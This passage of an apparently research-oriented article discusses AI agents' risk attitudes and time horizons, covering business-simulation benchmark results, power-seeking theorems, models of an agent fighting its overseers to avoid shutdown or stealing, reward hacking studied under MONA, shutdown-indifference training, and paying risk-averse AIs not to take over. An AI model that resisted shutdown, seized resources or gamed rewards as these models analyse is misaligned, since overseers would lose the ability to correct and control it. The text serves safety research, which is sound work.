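| Grok 4.20 | 3 | $0 | 36 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's results resemble those of the Split policy. One run ended at $11.3 million, and the other two went bankrupt around day 190. If a bankrupt run counts as zero, the model's average is $3.8 million and its median is zero. The three models that never went bankrupt all finished below their starting cash, even in their best runs. This could mean the best-scoring models accepted more risk in exchange for a higher average.

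Three runs are too few to show that a model reliably avoids bankruptcy. A model that goes bankrupt half the time would still survive all three runs 12.5% of the time. The three runs also used the same random seed, which controls much of the randomness in the simulated market, so they may understate how much results would vary between markets. The average number of days survived hides differences between surviving companies, because each counts as 500 days regardless of its final cash.

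Selecting models by their best run also favours those with more variable results, even if the models have no discounting or taste for risk. Suppose one model always ends with $4 million, and another ends with $12 million one third of the time and nothing otherwise. Both average $4 million, but over three runs the second model's best result averages $8.4 million, more than twice the first model's.

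### Lack of skill or a taste for risk

A bankruptcy doesn't show that the model accepted a gamble, because it may have thought the company was safe. Chen and colleagues' other measurements suggest that such misjudgments explain many of the worst results. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run, were much worse early on than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at forecasting their cash four weeks ahead. They also spent less of their advertising budget on the most effective channel than they would have by picking channels at random.

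The software around a model also affects its results. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when Chen and colleagues ran them in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, where the models took fewer actions per simulated day. A difference in results therefore doesn't have to come from a model's stable attitude to risk.

A simple program with fixed rules ended with $15.8 million, more than any language model. The models could therefore have earned more through better management alone. But Chen and colleagues chose the program's settings by trying many combinations, so its score is also the best of many results and doesn't show how risky its strategy was.

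The cash forecasts could help separate skill from risk-taking. If a model predicts a comfortable balance four weeks ahead and then goes bankrupt, it probably misjudged the situation. If it predicts a serious chance of bankruptcy and still spends heavily, it may have accepted the risk. The forecast would have to state the probability of running out of cash, because an expected balance alone doesn't show how much danger the model sees. Even then, a risk-neutral agent could make the same choice if heavy spending had the highest mean outcome. Only a choice between options with similar means would reveal a taste for risk.

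### Changing the number of days or rounds

Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the models to maximise their cash over that period. None finished with more than the starting $1 million. The researchers conclude that models also have trouble coordinating decisions towards a short-term goal.

The result doesn't show whether the shorter horizon made the models bolder. Growth costs money at first, so the best plan for 50 days may be to invest very little. The models could have lost money because they invested as if they had 500 days, because they gambled, or because they made ordinary mistakes. Comparing the 50-day runs with the first 50 days of the long runs would help separate these explanations, because a model that spends its money the same way in both is probably ignoring the horizon.

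At least one model took the end date into account. On day 469 of its best run, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to forecast its cash to the end. The forecast had weekly spending on operations falling from $35,000 to $7,000 over the last five weeks. This is the departure phase of a turnpike plan, in which spending on the future stops being worthwhile. The planned cut isn't a gamble, and a company with $12.6 million is so far from bankruptcy that limited liability gives it little reason to gamble.

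The coin game by Jarne Ornia and colleagues, with its sure $1 from silver and even odds of winning or losing $10 on gold, isolates the horizon much better, since it requires almost no business skill. The table extends the three-round calculation to other lengths and gives the highest expected final amount after each first choice:

| Rounds announced | Gold first | Silver first | Best first choice |
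|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.50 | $2.00 | Gold |
| 3 | $6.88 | $6.50 | Gold |
| 5 | $7.72 | $7.63 | Gold |
| 9 | $9.50 | $10.00 | Silver |
| 30 | $20.00 | $31.00 | Silver |

The two choices are equally good if the game has two, four, six, seven or eight rounds. From nine rounds on, silver is always better. In the middle of this range the difference is often only a few cents, so a model's choice reveals little. The experimenter should concentrate on games with one round or 30.

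A model that maximises its expected final amount should start with gold in the one-round game and silver in the 30-round game. A model that starts with gold in both may be risk-seeking, and one that starts with silver in both may be risk-averse. Either pattern could also mean that the model ignores the number of rounds.

The experimenter can ask the model to calculate the expected final amounts before it chooses. If it calculates them correctly but still picks the worse coin, lack of skill is a less likely explanation. Swapping the order of the coins would expose the kind of position effect that Rios-Sialer and colleagues found. In another version, the player would have to pay any debt in full. A model that maximises its expected final amount should then choose silver at every horizon, so limited liability can't explain any remaining gold choices.

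## Patience, power-seeking and short-horizon training

In the late-loss task, a patient agent played safe because it would have lost many later rewards if the run had ended. Designers welcome that caution when a run ends because a robot breaks, but it gives the agent a reason to prevent shutdown when a run ends because a person switches the agent off. Some safety researchers have therefore proposed shortening the agent's horizon, so that it loses little by being shut down. This reduces some dangers and increases others, because an agent that gives less weight to future rewards has less to gain from conflict but also less to lose if its overseers punish it.

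### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what agents with different goals have in common. They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there:

power(s) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the highest expected return from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E averages over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of ½. A state that lets the agent settle in either of two places has a power of ⅔. Neither value depends on γ.

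Turner and colleagues prove that under most reward functions, the best policy keeps a range of options available. Their proof relies on swapping rewards between states. Suppose shutdown is the best choice because it has the highest reward. If we swap that reward with the reward of a room where the agent could have stayed, the room becomes the better choice. There are many rooms and only one shutdown state, so most ways of distributing the rewards lead the agent away from shutdown.

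The tendency exists at any γ but can grow with it. Suppose the agent can shut down or walk through a corridor to ten rooms, and can stay in any room forever. If all rewards are random as before, shutdown is the best choice with probability

1 − ((1−γ)/2 + 10γ/11)

This is 50% at γ = 0, 13% at γ = 0.9 and 9% as γ approaches 1. The most impatient agent compares the shutdown state only with the corridor, while a patient one compares it with the best of the ten rooms. Neither agent faces a gamble, so the difference between them does not come from risk attitudes. There is risk only if an attempt to avoid shutdown can fail.

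The theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment and plans perfectly. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the argument to trained agents. It considers a new situation from which the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. Training doesn't determine the rewards there, so the same exchange of rewards is possible.

Turner and colleagues also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They didn't prove this, and Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that it doesn't follow from the theorems, since an agent can avoid shutdown without trying to disempower humanity.

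Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. With 100 such states and ten ordinary rooms, a very patient agent with random rewards would choose Dreamland about 91% of the time. If real agents would do this, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if they would treat all of Dreamland much like a single shutdown state, counting states is a poor way to predict their behaviour. Finally, Thorstad objects that an agent maximises the rewards it actually has, so we may learn little about the agent from what it would do under shuffled rewards.

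In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the idea in a more general setting that doesn't require discounted rewards. Tarsney concludes that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that in many situations we can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. Predictions are more reliable if the agent has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power. The theorems therefore give designers a reason to worry about patient agents whose goals they don't know, but not an estimate of how much power such agents would seek.

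### When conflict pays

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an agent that earns 1 per step. At each step its overseers shut it down with probability p. The agent can instead fight them once, at an immediate cost C, and then run forever. The gain from fighting is

Δ = −C + γ/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−p))

The last term is the value of cooperating. In one row of Saklakov's table, γ = 0.99, p = 1% and C = 1. Fighting is worth 99 − 1 = 98 and cooperating is worth 50.25, so the agent gains 47.75 by fighting. If C is 50 instead, fighting is worth 49, which is 1.25 less than cooperating, so the agent should cooperate.

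The gain from resisting shutdown rises with γ and p, and falls with C. If C is zero, resisting benefits the agent whenever γ exceeds 1/(1+√p), which is 0.91 when the chance of shutdown, p, is 1% and 0.76 when it is 10%. Overseers who shut agents down more readily therefore give them more reason to resist.

Saklakov assumes that the agent always wins, so fighting gives a certain return, while cooperating exposes the agent to random shutdown. At γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, the discounted return from cooperating has a standard deviation of about 29. If fighting subtracts 50 from the return, a risk-neutral agent would cooperate, but an agent that applies the entropic risk measure to the discounted return fights once β exceeds about 0.003. Risk aversion can discourage the agent from fighting only if it might lose.

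Suppose that a failed attempt ends the run. With p = 1% and C = 1, an agent with γ = 0.99 fights if it has more than a 52% chance of winning. At γ = 0.999, a 9% chance is enough. As in the late-gain task, the benefit comes later, so greater patience makes the agent accept worse odds.

### When impatience is more dangerous

The effect reverses if misbehaviour pays immediately and the punishment comes later. Suppose the same agent can steal 5 now, but there is a 50% chance that its overseers find out and shut it down 20 steps later:

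| γ | Chance of winning needed to fight | Expected later reward lost by stealing | Steals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Never fights | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.97 | 81% | 5.6 | No |
| 0.99 | 52% | 16.8 | No |
| 0.999 | 9% | 36.5 | No |

Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 prevents the fight but causes the theft. A value around 0.97 prevents the theft, and also prevents the fight if the agent is unlikely to win. The safe range depends on how quickly overseers detect theft and how much the agent can steal, so a value that is safe in one task may not be safe in another.

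Patience can also delay an attempt. Saklakov's model leaves out the possibility that the agent's chances improve over time. Suppose an agent that cares only about a single prize can try for it now with a 30% chance of success or in 20 steps with a 90% chance, and still faces a 1% chance of shutdown per step. At γ = 0.9 the agent takes the worse gamble by trying now, and fails 70% of the time. At γ = 0.99 it waits, which makes it more likely to succeed and gives its overseers no early warning.

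### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a way to train agents with γ = 0 that can still carry out long tasks. After each action, the agent receives its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer must not base this score on what happens later, so training never rewards an action for consequences that the overseer didn't foresee.

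The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps that together earn a high reward in a way its designers don't want. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three environments:

| Task | What ordinary training could teach the agent | What the designers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write tests that are trivial to pass | Write varied tests that reflect the problem |
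| Rewrite a loan application, then decide on it | Hide the applicant's nationality in the text and use it | Decide without knowing the nationality |
| Move blocks in a grid watched by a camera | Block the camera and score twice | Score once |

The first two tasks used language models based on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to reward hacking in all three tasks, while MONA did not. In the programming task, agents trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but their programs did much better on high-quality tests that the agents hadn't written. This held across ten training runs of each method.

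MONA doesn't prevent bad actions that earn a high reward in one step, such as flattering a user. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. In a further experiment, multi-step reward hacking could return when the approval score depended on real outcomes. MONA agents may also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues therefore didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

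Under MONA, the agent's risk attitude depends on the overseer's judgment instead of γ. In the late-loss task with 200 steps, the risky option earns an extra 0.5 now but has a 1% chance of losing 199 later rewards. An overseer who knows this lowers the option's score by 1.99, so the agent chooses the safe option even though its γ is 0. An overseer who thinks the chance is below 0.25% subtracts less than 0.5, and the agent takes the risk. A cautious overseer can make the agent risk-averse by subtracting more than the expected loss.

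### Indifference to the length of a run

Elliott Thornley has proposed a different way to remove the incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent would have preferences only between runs of the same length. It would prefer collecting ten coins in 50 steps to collecting five in 50 steps, but would have no preference between either of these and any run of 100 steps.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents towards this goal in small grid worlds. The agents collect coins and can press a button that makes the game last longer. The training reward, called DReST, is discounted for repeatedly choosing the same game length, not for delay, so that agents learn to choose all available lengths equally often. The researchers also measure usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length.

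In Saklakov's model, such an agent has no reason to fight at any γ, because fighting only makes its run longer. It might still fight if winning let it collect more coins per step.

When an agent ignores its influence on the length of a run, its attitude to risk depends on what counts as the end of the run. If an accident in the late-loss task ends the run, the agent has no reason to avoid it. The risky option gives 50% more reward for any given length, so the agent takes it at every step. A designer can prevent this by letting the run continue with zero reward after an accident. The accident then lowers the agent's total reward without changing the length, so the agent has a reason to avoid accidents but none to avoid shutdown. A change in γ always affects both incentives.

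### Paying cautious agents

Thornley and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) that developers should train AI systems to be risk-averse about their own resources. If a system turned out to have bad goals, developers could then pay it to cooperate. They recommend the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the system's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments. This is the exponential utility behind the entropic risk measure, with α in place of β.

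Suppose the system has a 50% chance of taking over the world, ends up with nothing if it fails, and believes there is a 51% chance its developers will keep a promise to pay it. At α = 0.01, an offer of $394 is enough to make it cooperate, because its utility can never exceed 1 and $394 already gives it 0.98. If it discounts future payments at 10% a year, this offer is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral system would demand about half the world's resources even if it fully trusted the offer.

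The target range for risk aversion is wide. At α = 0.000001, the system is almost risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000, but developers could still buy its cooperation for about $3.94 million. However, a system that is too risk-averse would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of receiving $394.

The scheme works only if the system considers payment more likely than a successful takeover. Thornley and MacAskill accept that it would fail for an extremely powerful system that was almost certain to win. They hope developers could first pay weaker systems to reveal their goals and help with safety research.

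In a LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a reader argued that risk-averse systems might wait until takeover became easier, while bolder ones might try early and fail, giving people a clear warning. Thornley replied that risk-neutral systems would also need a reasonable chance of success before trying, so waiting for that warning would be dangerous. Early failures are useful evidence, but relying on them means accepting that some attempts will succeed. The reader also worried that a system with hidden goals might be too cautious to accept any deal.

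On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *Risk-Averse AIs* found it strange to think developers could teach a system risk aversion but not better goals. Thornley and MacAskill's main answer is that risk aversion is easier to reward correctly. A trainer can calculate which of two gambles the utility function favours, but may not be able to tell whether a million lines of code follow the user's instructions. It is harder to know whether a system trained on small gambles would make the same kind of choice about a takeover.

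### Does risk aversion carry over to high stakes?

Current models are mostly not risk-averse. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.6 tokens. GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.5, the closest the test could measure to the risk-neutral value of 10. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than other recent models, and Claude Opus 5.5 was even more risk-averse and often refused to choose. These tests used only even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues caution that they may not predict how models behave as agents.

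Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained the model Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then tested it on choices with astronomically high stakes, where it could cooperate for a modest payment or rebel for a small chance of a vast one:

| Training method | Chose to cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
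| Changing the model's internal activity directly | 39% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Imitating risk-averse answers | 70% |

The model learned something from small gambles that carried over to much larger ones. But if a system cooperated 70% of the time and its choices were independent, it would cooperate through five opportunities to rebel only 17% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet reliable enough to serve as a failsafe. The model's choices were also hypothetical, so it never had anything to gain from rebelling.

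Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues tried to make risk aversion part of a model's character in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026). They wrote descriptions such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and trained four models to behave as if these descriptions were always in their instructions. The training didn't include the multiple-choice gambles used in the test. When they changed the test's format, for example by replacing numerical odds with words such as "likely", the two character-trained Qwen models chose the intended option about 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original format. But direct training did as well or better on the two Gemma models, and the larger one became too cautious when a gamble was only slightly favourable.

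The training also made all four models express a stronger preference for immediate rewards in a questionnaire, although nobody had trained them to be impatient. A cautious character may prefer early rewards because later ones seem less certain. Stated preferences may not predict real choices, but the result suggests that developers can't assume they are changing risk aversion alone.

### Whether a short horizon can replace risk aversion

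The agent that could fight or steal shows what each setting contributes. Here, the agent applies the entropic risk measure to its whole discounted return:

| γ | Risk aversion β | Chance of winning needed to fight | Steals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | Never fights | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | Never fights | Yes |
| 0.999 | 0 | 9% | No |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 84% | No |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 92% | Yes |

A short horizon can't replace risk aversion. At γ = 0.9, everything available after step 20 is worth at most 1.2 today, so the agent steals the 5 however risk-averse it is. A patient agent with moderate risk aversion refuses to steal and fights only if it is very likely to win. The same agent with β = 0.1 also steals, because it prefers a sure gain now to an uncertain future, which is the problem Thornley and MacAskill describe.

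Risk aversion can't replace a short horizon either. If the agent is certain to win, all three patient versions fight and both impatient ones cooperate. A designer who fears a takeover that is nearly certain to succeed therefore needs to remove the benefit of winning. In this model, either a short horizon or indifference to the length of a run does that.

A short horizon is hard to combine with risk aversion, because deals depend on the system's patience. If the developers in the $394 example can pay only after five years, a system that discounts payments at 10% a year needs a promise of about $633. At 50% a year it needs about $3,000, and if its horizon is shorter than five years, no promise is large enough. The side effect that Dhoot and colleagues found would cause the same problem if it extended to real choices. Developers who had made a system risk-averse to buy its cooperation cheaply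 would then have to pay it early or offer it more.
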